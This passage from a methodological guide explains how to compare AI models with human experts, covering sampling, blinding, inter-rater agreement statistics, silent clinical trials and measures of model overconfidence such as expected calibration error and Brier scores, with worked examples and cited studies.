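Stratified sampling divides the cases into groups, called strata, and draws a chosen number at random from each. The evaluator might take 100 emergencies and 100 other messages. Suppose the model agrees with the experts on 60% of the emergencies and 95% of the rest. The plain average over the sample is 77.5%, which describes no real clinic. To estimate agreement across the clinic's messages, the evaluator has to weight each stratum by its true share:

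0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 95% = 94.3%

Both results belong in the report, because 94.3% alone would hide the poor result on emergencies. The easiest way to spot a missing correction is to compare the mix of cases in the sample with the mix in live use.

Some samples leave out cases needed for a full test. The radiologists in the report-checking study reviewed 300 reports, 100 each from X-ray, CT and MRI, and every one contained a confirmed error. Such a set can measure how many errors a reader finds, but not how often the reader flags a correct report as wrong. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* excluded scans on which senior radiologists could not confidently agree whether there was a blood clot in the lungs. This made the reference answers clearer, but the accuracy figures apply only to cases that experts can settle, and hospitals have to read the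 uncertain scans too.

Evaluators should also count independent cases, not just ratings. The summarisation dataset SummEval contains 1,600 summaries because 16 systems each summarised the same 100 news articles. Scores for summaries of the same article tend to be correlated, so treating all 1,600 as independent would make the results look more precise than they are. Evaluators can avoid this by resampling whole articles when they calculate the uncertainty range.

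### Giving experts the same information

If the model is given only a radiograph and the doctor also knows that the patient fell off a ladder, their answers may differ because of that extra information, not skill. In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, an emergency physician with ten years' experience therefore read chest radiographs without any history, laboratory results or earlier images. The researchers describe this as a controlled experiment, not a reconstruction of emergency practice.

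Giving experts the same information as the model shows a hospital which of them reads the evidence better, while giving experts their usual information shows whether the model would add anything to what staff already know. An evaluator can learn both by recording each expert's answer to the model's information, then showing the expert the full record and asking again. If experts often change their answers after seeing the full record, the model is probably missing something important. Comments such as "I would need to know the patient's age" are an early sign of the same problem.

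A rushed or bored panel sets a low baseline, which makes the model look stronger than it is. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report how long participants had and which resources they could use. For full credit, developers should also report how they motivated participants and how long a typical question took. Developers often give people a shorter version of the test to save money, and the standard requires them to disclose any such difference.

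### Collecting answers before anyone sees the model's

Seeing a model's suggestion can change an expert's answer and their confidence in it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers' labels moved towards a language model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task. The researchers left open whether specialists would be influenced less. Until that is settled, it is safer to record the expert's answer and confidence before showing them the model's suggestion.

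Experts can still see the model's answer after recording their own. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, six intensive care doctors looked for collapsed lungs on radiographs. They recorded an answer for each image, then saw the AI's heatmap and recorded a second answer, so the researchers could measure both the doctors' independent performance and the effect of the AI. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators likewise saw a model's labels only after making their own. The model had correctly labeled some examples that they had missed, such as one in which an Italian speaker remarks that a dish doesn't look vegetarian, and so is probably a vegetarian.

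A second look is safe only if the first answer cannot change. The software in the radiology report study locked each assessment on submission. Blinding can also cover the data analysts, who make many small decisions about exclusions and borderline matches. In *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, the three specialists who set the reference diagnoses never saw the models' outputs, and the statisticians did not know which outputs matched until the dataset was final.

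In a study by Ben Shitrit and colleagues, physicians gave the models' answers a median rating of 4 out of 5 whether or not they knew the source, which seems to suggest that blinding makes little difference. But the two stages used different questions, and in the first the physicians had also put their own questions to the models. With 75 ratings in each stage from only five people, the study cannot rule out a modest bias. Because it measured ratings, it also doesn't show whether a doctor who has seen a diagnosis would have thought of it alone.

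Evaluators should collect confidence ratings from the experts and the model in the same form, preferably as a probability that the answer is right. It also helps to record with each answer how long the expert took, which sources they consulted and whether they say they used AI.

### When the human answers come from an AI

Hiding the model's output from experts achieves little if they use another chatbot to answer. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology and related fields. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 reported seeing responses generated by a language model. Among those with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, 60% reported this, which suggests that some of the others had missed such responses. Nine of the 155 researchers said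 they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using language models for open-ended questions.

Precautions were common but weak. Of the 44 who had seen AI-generated answers, 41 had expected them and 31 had taken precautions. Most of those 31 had used warnings or attention checks, and ten had disabled copying and pasting, which slows people down but doesn't stop them retyping an answer. Detection relied mainly on AI-like style and unusually fast completion, both of which can be misleading. Six of the 44 kept suspect answers in their data without special treatment.

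This evidence comes from crowdworkers, and the rate among paid experts may be very different. But experts who work remotely have the same tools, and those who use an AI assistant every day may not see it as breaking the rules. The instructions therefore need to be specific. McCaslin and colleagues' sample wording allows internet access but excludes AI tools. Search engines now often place an AI-written answer above their results, so the instructions also need to address those answers explicitly.

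Supervised sessions are the strongest protection against experts using AI assistants, but they cost more and make recruitment harder. A cheaper check is to include a few cases on which popular assistants give the same distinctive wrong answer. Some experts will make that mistake unaided, so the evaluator needs a supervised group for comparison. If the remote group makes the mistake much more often, its answers are probably not independent of the assistants.

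### Measuring agreement

*Inter-rater agreement* is how far assessors give the same answer. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which they match, but two people can often match by chance, especially when one answer is very common. Suppose two experts each judge whether 100 chatbot replies are safe:

| | Expert B: unsafe | Expert B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert A: unsafe** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
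| **Expert A: safe** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 replies. But each calls 90% of replies safe, so if they judged independently of each other they would both say "safe" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "unsafe" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the same way as CAPA, the measure that Goel and colleagues used for pairs of models. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

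κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1. The score is low here because the experts agreed on only five of the 15 replies that at least one of them called unsafe. If each expert had called half the replies unsafe and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. Kappas are therefore hard to compare across samples with different mixes of cases, so evaluators should publish the full table.

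Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The table contains 200 ratings, 20 "unsafe" and 180 "safe". Two of these ratings drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 20 × 180 / (200 × 199), or 18.1%. The experts differed on 10% of replies, so alpha is 1 − 10/18.1, or 0.45. The two statistics are usually close for two raters and a yes-or-no question, but alpha also handles larger panels, missing answers and numerical scales. On a five-point scale, the interval version of alpha squares the difference between two scores, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5.

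Correcting for chance can considerably change how strong agreement appears. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* compared a judge with physician reviewers on 1,285 exchanges between patients and a Mayo Clinic assistant. The judge and physicians agreed on 93.1% of exchanges, but kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.852. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 53% by chance alone.

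### How a procedure can manufacture agreement

High agreement shows that experts' answers are consistent, but not that they are correct. In *Multimodal Large Language Model for Fracture Detection in Emergency Orthopedic Trauma*, two specialists read radiographs without seeing the AI's output and reached a kappa of 0.89. A third specialist settled the 46 cases they disagreed on. Only selected patients had a CT or MRI scan. As with the dental radiographs described earlier, neither the kappa nor the third reader would reveal a fracture that the image did not show.

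Agreement can also rise because of what the evaluator asks the raters to do. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), three experts scored news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. In the first round their alpha was 0.41, lower than the 0.49 of five crowdworkers who scored the same summaries. In a second round, the experts could see one another's scores, and their alpha rose to 0.71.

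Under the second-round rule, an expert had to recheck any score that was more than two points away from a colleague's if the other two experts were within one point of each other. Suppose two experts give a summary 4 and 5 for consistency, and the third gives it 1 after noticing an invented fact. The third expert must then recheck the score. If that expert gives in and raises it, alpha, the measure of agreement, rises but the panel's answer gets worse. Alpha would also rise if the third expert had simply misread the summary and corrected the score, but then the panel's answer would improve. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledged the danger and encouraged the experts to remain critical, but we can't tell from the rise in alpha from 0.41 to 0.71 how many changes were corrections and how many were concessions.

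Later work on summaries has used stronger versions of the method. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), three raters discussed every score that differed by two or more points until all three were within one point, which guarantees high agreement. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) reports that alpha rose from 0.70 to 0.86 between rounds and treats this as validation of its evaluation framework. It attributes part of the rise to better guidelines, and that part is a real improvement. But alpha after a revision round mostly measures how well the revision worked, and the first round is a better guide to how independent experts would judge new cases.

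*Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models* (2025) excluded raters whose rankings correlated below 0.4 with other raters' for a given model. This removes careless raters, but also careful ones who see something the others miss. Testing raters flagged this way on a few cases with known answers would help tell the two apart.

In the lung-clot study, whenever the AI and the radiologists disagreed, three senior radiologists discussed the case and set the final diagnosis. This can catch human errors, but it also means that the AI's output can influence the standard it is scored against, and no one reviews the mistakes that the AI and the radiologists share.

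Discussion among experts can still be useful. Evaluators can keep the independent first answers as the record of what experts think and store any later consensus separately, with the reason for each change. They should also label each answer with an identifier for the expert who gave it. If three experts score a reply 1, 5 and 5, the average of 3.7 matches none of their scores, yet a model that also gives a score of 3.7 would appear to agree perfectly with the panel.

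### One judge, two panels

Developers often quote an automated judge's correlation with human ratings as if it described the judge alone. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, could test this assumption on SummEval because Fabbri and colleagues kept every rater's scores. Narayanan had one judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, score all 1,600 summaries and compared its scores with each panel's average.

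| Quality | Judge with experts | Judge with crowd | Experts with crowd | One crowdworker with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer could describe this judge as reasonably good or as useless depending on which panel it had hired. The judge's weakness doesn't explain the difference, because the human experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did. Across six Qwen judges from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, average correlation with the experts rose with size from 0.13 to 0.55, but correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.053.

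Each crowdworker agreed fairly well with the others, as the last column shows, so the crowd's scores were not random. The estimated reliability of the panel's average, meaning how closely a second panel of the same kind would reproduce it, was 0.82 to 0.83 for the crowd and 0.71 to 0.96 for the experts. Researchers often correct a correlation for noisy human ratings by dividing it by the square root of this reliability. For coherence, that would raise the judge's correlation with the crowd only from 0.030 to 0.033. The correction assumes that the panel measures the right thing with some noise, so it can't detect a panel that consistently measures something else.

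Narayanan then found that differences between the systems explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, no more than expected by chance. Crowdworkers consistently scored summaries of some articles higher than summaries of others, whichever system wrote them. The source article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in their scores, compared with 6% expected by chance. Neither summary length nor a general impression influencing all four scores explained the gap between the panels.

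The crowd's scores, however reliable, are therefore of no use for ranking summarisation systems. The experts' scores separate the systems better, but that doesn't show that they are right. Differences between systems explain 34% of the variation in (log) summary length, compared with an average of 27% for the experts' scores, so a scorer that only counted words would pass the same test. Narayanan says that the result supports no conclusion about the skill of either group. To decide between them, at least on factual consistency, someone could check each statement in a sample of summaries against the original articles.

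The cause of the gap is also unknown. Both panels had the same instructions, but only the experts went through the second round with visible scores. The result also comes from one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt template, whose wording differed from the raters' instructions. But Narayanan cites a precedent in machine translation, a 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues in which professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems substantially differently.

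Few datasets let anyone repeat the check. Narayanan audited 13 resources for validating judges, and only SummEval supported the check for individual items. Some of the others never had two groups rate the same material. ChaosNLI published label counts without annotator identities, and HelpSteer2 released only the three ratings per item that agreed best. One widely available copy of SummEval contains only a single averaged score for each summary, so the two panels can't be compared.

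### Silent trials

Hospitals have the most experience running a model alongside professionals on live cases, through the silent deployments described earlier. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list other names for the practice, including silent trial, silent evaluation and shadow evaluation.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026) shows how unsettled the method is. The reviewers found 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and kept 75. These differed widely in what they called the trial, how they described it and its purpose. The few checks against clinicians' on-site findings varied greatly in thoroughness. Few studies discussed how staff would use the tool. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), there are still no formal guidelines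 for silent trials. McCradden leads CANAIRI, an international project that is developing some.

A silent trial can expose failures that tests on stored data miss. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 in the silent trial. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random infant with an obstruction above a random infant without one, so 0.50 is no better than chance. The researchers traced the drop to changes in the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format. After they corrected these, AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

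Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022) describe one trial more fully in *From compute to care*. Their model, CHARTwatch, predicts which patients on a general medical ward at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto will die or need intensive care. It ran silently from November 2019. The team planned to run it this way for four months but added six more when COVID-19 disrupted the ward. During this time the hospital changed its test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, so the team had to rescale the results. Unreliable database connections also forced them to drop medications and nurses' notes from the inputs, but this did not affect performance.

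AUC was 0.79 in the silent period and 0.76 in the first 19 months of live use. The team had set the alarm threshold so that 40% of alerted patients would deteriorate, under a wider definition that included transfer to palliative care or a step-up unit. Only 31% did in the silent period, and 27% in live use. The live figure is harder to interpret because an alert can prompt a transfer that then counts as a correct prediction, which is a good reason to measure accuracy while the system is still silent.

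CHARTwatch's predictions were scored against patient outcomes, so the results don't show whether an experienced nurse would have picked out the same patients. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* describes a silent trial that compared an AI system with radiologists. From April to July 2023, the system analysed every chest and rib radiograph from a hospital's emergency department. It logged the location of each suspected fracture but did not show it to the radiologists, who wrote their reports as usual. A program then searched those reports for phrases such as "rib fracture" and "no evidence of" and classified each report as positive, negative or ambiguous. To test the program, the researchers had people read 200 randomly chosen reports.

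Using routine reports to collect parallel answers takes little extra work, because the radiologists were writing them anyway. But these answers are less suitable than those from a panel set up for the purpose. Radiologists do not state their confidence as a probability in routine reports, and one report per patient is not enough to measure how often two radiologists would differ. A radiologist looking for pneumonia may also leave out an old rib fracture, which would make a correct AI finding look like a false alarm. A hospital could address much of this by sending a random sample of the same images to two further radiologists, who would answer the AI's exact question and state their confidence without seeing the report or the AI's output.

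*High Time for Pathology AI* points out that even a well-run silent trial cannot directly show whether a tool reduces workload or reporting time, because by design nobody is using the tool yet.

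## Measuring overconfidence against expert answers

To find out whether a model is overconfident, an evaluator needs a confidence figure for each answer and a reference answer to score the model's answer against. Both can distort the result, because different ways of obtaining confidence give different figures for the same model, and the right reference answer is hard to define when experts disagree.

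### Getting a confidence figure from a model

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for the probability that its answer is right, or for a probability for every option in a multiple-choice question. If the probabilities for the options don't add up to 100%, the evaluator can divide each one by the total. This method works with any model, but models tend to give round figures. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that on one set of questions 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% from reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

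Token probabilities give a finer measure of confidence than the confidence a model states. A language model writes text in short units called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. When the answer is a single letter, the evaluator can use that letter's probability as the confidence. Some companies don't release token probabilities, and these probabilities are hard to interpret for reasoning models. Once a model has written in its reasoning that the answer is C, the letter C is almost certain to come next, even if the reasoning was doubtful. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares the two measures on four reasoning models. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in four of seven comparisons, whereas token probabilities had consistently done better in models without written reasoning.

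Repeated sampling needs no access to the model's internals. The evaluator asks the same question several times and uses the share of runs that give the most common answer as the confidence estimate. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that learned an outdated drug dose and repeats it every time would score 100%. The estimate is also crude when there are few runs. With three runs, the only possible shares are 33%, 67% and 100%.

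Measured overconfidence can depend heavily on how a model's confidence is obtained. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried several methods on Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On expert-level chemistry questions, Llama was right about a third of the time with every method. Its calibration error (explained below) was 59 points with a three-run sampling method, 51 with stated confidence and 29 with token probabilities. It fell to 22 when the researchers asked the model how many of ten questions it could answer and collected the answers in a separate prompt.

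On high-school biology, where Llama was right about 90% of the time, that last method raised the error from 2 points to 10. Asking separately may mostly lower the model's confidence, which helps on hard questions but hurts on easy ones. The method also produces only one figure for ten questions, so it can't show which answers need checking.

*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the confidence a reasoning model states before working on a problem from the confidence it states afterwards. The first estimates whether the model can solve the problem, and the second estimates whether its answer is correct. Experts usually rate a finished answer, so their rating is best compared with the second.

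### Scoring the confidence figures

In the hundred-case example near the start, the model's average stated confidence was 92%. It was right on 80 cases and agreed with the expert on 73. Suppose the evaluator now sorts the 100 answers by stated confidence into groups, called bins:

| Average stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap (points) | Match the expert | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
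| 75% | 10 | 8 (80%) | −5 | 7 (70%) | +5 |
| 85% | 20 | 14 (70%) | +15 | 12 (60%) | +25 |
| 95% | 50 | 41 (82%) | +13 | 38 (76%) | +19 |
| 100% | 20 | 17 (85%) | +15 | 16 (80%) | +20 |
| All: 92% | 100 | 80 (80%) | +12 | 73 (73%) | +19 |

A *reliability diagram* plots these bins, with average confidence along the bottom and the share of right answers up the side. A perfectly calibrated model's points would lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and here three of the four are below.

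*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average size of the gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) · |*a_b* − *c_b*|

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b*, *N* is the total number of answers, and *a_b* and *c_b* are the share correct and the average confidence in that bin. The model's ECE against the truth is 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.5 × 13 + 0.2 × 15, or 13 points. The overall gap is only 12 points because underconfidence in the 75% bin cancels some of the overconfidence in the other bins, whereas ECE ignores the direction of each gap. The model's ECE against the expert's answers is 19 points.

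The *Brier score*, which doesn't require bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer given with 95% confidence, the squared difference is 0.0025 if the answer is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. A perfect score is 0. If every answer in the table has its bin's average confidence, the model scores 0.175.

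A model that was right equally often but stated 80% every time would score better, at 0.16, and its ECE would be zero. But its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. The confidence of the model in the table is hardly more useful, since it averages 92.3% on right answers and 90.8% on wrong ones. Evaluators should report those two averages alongside the ECE, because a model can have a good ECE even when its confidence barely differs between right and wrong answers.

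*TCSAlgBench* (2026) tested models on 398 proof challenges in theoretical computer science and used an automatic verifier to check the results. The verifier accepted about 2% of the proofs from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and the model's calibration error was also about 2%. A model can achieve such a low calibration error by giving almost every proof a very low probability of being correct, even if it can't recognise the few that succeed. *TCSAlgBench* calls for reliability diagrams, Brier scores and expert labels to interpret such figures.

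### How many labelled items a bin needs

Chance alone can open a gap in a small bin. If a share *a* of the *n* answers in a bin are right, the standard error of that share is √(*a*(1−*a*)/*n*). A common rule is to take a gap seriously when it is at least two standard errors wide. For a gap *g*, the bin then needs at least

*n* = 4*a*(1−*a*) / *g*²

If 80% of the answers are right, detecting a 10-point gap takes at least 64 labelled items and detecting a 5-point gap takes at least 256. If half are right, the figures are 100 and 400. These are minimums because when the true gap is exactly two standard errors, the measured gap will fall short of the threshold about half the time. A study designed to find a 10-point gap should therefore plan for roughly twice as many items. The calculation assumes that the items are independent and the reference answers are correct.

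By this rule, the 13-point gap in the table's 95% bin is meaningful, because 50 answers give a standard error of 5.4 points. The 15-point gap in the 85% bin is not, because 20 answers give a standard error of 10 points. In the 100% bin, a single mistake disproves a claim of certainty, but measuring the size of the overconfidence takes many more answers.

Small bins also inflate the ECE. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on ten answers, and each has an 80% chance of being right. The share of right answers will differ from 80% by about 10 points on average. ECE ignores the direction of each bin's gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out, and a well-calibrated model can look poorly calibrated in a small study. Evaluators with few expert labels can use two or three bins with equal numbers of answers, or rely on the overall gap. With 100 answers and 80% right, the overall gap has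 a standard error of 4 points, so the 12-point gap in the example is unlikely to be due to chance, though the gaps in most of the individual bins could be.

### What human confidence adds

Asking experts how confident they are shows whether a model is surer than they are on the same items. Misleading cases can make anyone overconfident. If a model and an expert panel both report 90% confidence on a set of cases and both get 70% right, the model is badly overconfident, but giving the cases to the panel instead would not help. Comparing confidence can also reveal answers where the model is sure and the experts are not, which is a reason to recheck those answers before the outcomes are known.

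In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) compared human and model confidence through live quiz contests. Each of their 243 questions was a series of clues that became easier, and players could interrupt as soon as they thought they knew the answer. A right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 5, so players had to judge when they were sure enough to answer. Seventeen teams of experienced quiz players took part, and 55 of the 93 matches set a human team against GPT-4, GPT-4o or Mistral-7B. A model interrupted when its confidence passed a threshold the researchers had set using records of earlier human games.

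The models interrupted with wrong answers more often than people did, and with right answers less often. To check whether lack of knowledge alone explained this, the researchers had fifteen players guess after every clue and say whether they would interrupt. When their guess was right, people were generally more than 50% likely to interrupt, while the models stayed below 45%. When their guess was wrong, people were usually less likely to interrupt than the models. Changing a model's threshold for interrupting would have raised or lowered both of its rates together, so the threshold alone can't explain why the models did worse on both.

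The contests somewhat favored people, because the question writers could see GPT-3.5's guesses as they worked and revised clues that it answered too early, while keeping the questions answerable for humans. GPT-4o still had a slightly better ratio of right to wrong interruptions than the human players in every subject. The best human teams did much better than the weakest, so the outcome of such a comparison depends heavily on who is on the panel.

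Sung and colleagues also propose a measure called CalScore, which gives more weight to confident mistakes on clues that people have not yet solved. For each clue, *g* is 1 if the model's guess is right and −1 if it is wrong, *c* is its confidence, and *h* is the share of human teams that have already answered correctly. For each question,

CalScore = 1 − *r*(average of (1 − *h*)·*g*·*c*)

where *r* rescales the average to run from 0 to 1, and a lower score is better. A wrong guess at 90% confidence contributes −0.9 to the average if no team has the answer yet, but only −0.18 if 80% of teams do. The heavier penalty makes sense, because people who don't know the answer themselves are less likely to notice that the model is wrong.

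However, CalScore can reward overconfidence. Take a model that is right 60% of the time on clues that no team has solved. If it states 60% confidence, its average is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.12. If it states 100%, its average rises to 0.20 and its CalScore improves. The Brier score avoids this problem because a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. The two measures also ranked the leading models differently when the researchers used stated confidence. GPT-4o had the better Brier score (0.266 against 0.274), but GPT-4 had the better CalScore (0.588 against 0.604).

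### How overconfident are people by comparison?

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave five models 10,000 yes-or-no questions that a program built by combining facts from Wikidata. They also recruited non-experts online to answer ten questions each from a subset of 2,000.

| | Share right | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
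|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 |
| OpenAI o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 |

When people stated 100% confidence, they were right 81% of the time, not much better than the stronger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The gap was wider for less confident answers. GPT-4o's accuracy fell about 26 points with each 10-point drop in confidence, so it was right roughly 54% of the time when it stated 90% confidence. People's accuracy fell only about 5 points with the same drop, and they were still right 54% of the time when they stated 50%.

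People and models were also unsure about different questions. Across questions, the correlation between average human confidence and average model confidence was only 0.08, so an evaluator can't assume that a model will be less confident on the questions that people are unsure about.

In a second experiment by Sun and colleagues, people answered a question, saw an AI's answer, and could then revise their own. Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 points, but confidence rose by more. People's overconfidence started at about 4 points. Seeing the AI's answer added 4.2 points, and seeing the AI's confidence as well added 7.6. Answers that the AI had given with 80% to 90% confidence didn't make people more accurate, but still made them considerably more overconfident. This supports the earlier advice to record experts' confidence before they see any AI output.

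Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study led from Carnegie Mellon University. People and successive versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku predicted how well they would do at answering trivia, forecasting sports and awards results, and recognising sketches, then estimated how well they had done. Both groups were overconfident at first, but people lowered their estimates afterwards and the models generally did not. Gemini predicted that it would recognise about 10 of 20 sketches, recognised fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had recognised more than 14. Sonnet tended to be less overconfident than the other models.

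Question difficulty explains part of the variation between such studies. Michael and colleagues tested five reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4) and six chat models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two versions of Llama 3.1). Across all question sets, average confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%. But the models were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic problems from a law school entrance test, and mostly underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia. Psychologists have known about this *hard-easy effect* in people since the 1970s. It arises when confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

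To isolate the effect, the researchers built a test called LifeEval. It gives the model a person's sex and an age they reached. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables supply the true probability. The models were overconfident with a 1-year margin, where their average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%, but underconfident with a 20-year margin, at 80.5% against 92.0%. Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.7 points compared with 15.

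LifeEval had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better. Its results do illustrate why an overconfidence figure means little unless you know how difficult the cases were. A hospital that tests a model on its hardest cases will probably find more overconfidence than one that tests the same model on routine cases. Collecting experts' answers and confidence on the same cases accounts for differences in difficulty, because the experts and the model face the same cases.

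### Newer models

Tests from 2026 still find overconfidence, but not in every model. In *AgentTime* (2026), models estimated their own scores on programming tasks without seeing the hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points, and their estimates were only weakly related to their actual scores on each task. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that earned less than 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it estimated 86% on runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

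*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence between 90 and 100, while the confidence levels of Anthropic's Fable 5 varied more. When nearly all the answers fall in one ten-point bin, the evaluator has to split that bin into smaller ones to learn anything from a reliability diagram.

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), two of 15 models achieved better Brier scores than a human on 200 multiple-choice questions, and several did worse than a baseline of calibrated guessing. There was only one human tester, so the result doesn't show that a model can beat a whole profession. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Even the direction of the calibration error changed between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so evaluators have to measure a new version's confidence again instead of reusing an old correction.

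### Why a faithful model can look miscalibrated

Expected calibration error (ECE) requires one correct answer for each item. When experts disagree, evaluators usually use the majority's answer, and this can make the better of two models look worse.

Suppose experts split 60/40 on every item, and two models always choose the majority's answer, one with a confidence of 0.6 and the other with 1.0. If the majority's answer counts as correct, both models are always right, so the first appears underconfident by 0.4 and the second appears perfectly calibrated. But a randomly chosen expert would agree with either model only 60% of the time.

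| Stated confidence | Error against the majority answer | Error against a randomly chosen expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue more generally in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that a model whose probabilities exactly match the spread of human answers should count as perfectly calibrated, yet ECE penalises it wherever people disagree. They demonstrated this on part of ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their artificial model gave each answer a probability equal to the share of people who chose it. Its ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary trained classifier that chose the majority answer only 74% of the time.

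Baan and colleagues' main alternative is a distance calculated separately for each item. It adds up the absolute differences between the model's probability for each answer and the share of people who chose it, then halves the total. In the 60/40 example, this distance is 0 for the model that assigns 0.6 to the majority answer, and 0.4 for the model that assigns it 1.0. The paper also compares how spread out the two distributions are, and whether both rank the answers in the same order.

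*Temperature scaling*, a standard correction, can improve one measure much more than another. It divides a model's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but reduced the model's average distance from the human answers only from 0.26 to 0.22. It removed some of the worst mismatches but also worsened some predictions that had matched people well.

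Measuring this distance requires many answers per item, which expert panels rarely provide. A small panel can make a contested question look settled. If a profession is split 60/40 on a question, three randomly chosen members will all agree 28% of the time.

### Calibrating to the spread of answers

Correcting a model's overall confidence takes far fewer labels. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, fitted corrections to different kinds of label and measured the ECE against the answer of a randomly chosen annotator. They call this the "true label", although it is one person's opinion and may be wrong. These are the results, in percentage points, for one model that classifies small photographs and another that judges the sentence pairs in ChaosNLI:

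| Correction | Photographs | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97 | 27.79 |
| Temperature fitted to majority answers | 4.29 | 10.55 |
| Temperature fitted to softened majority answers | 1.57 | 4.16 |
| Temperature fitted to one random person's answer per item | 1.45 | 2.82 |
| Temperature fitted to everyone's answers | 1.51 | 3.22 |
| More flexible correction fitted to everyone's answers | 1.25 | 2.57 |

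Using one expert answer per item worked about as well as using all of them in all eight combinations of model and dataset. The 60/40 example helps explain why. If the evaluator asks one randomly chosen expert about each of 1,000 items, about 600 will give the majority's answer, so the evaluator can recover the correct confidence of 0.6 from the whole set, though not from any single item. About 250 items were enough for a stable correction on the photographs. The evaluator has to assign experts to items at random, because using one expert throughout would calibrate the model to that person's habits.

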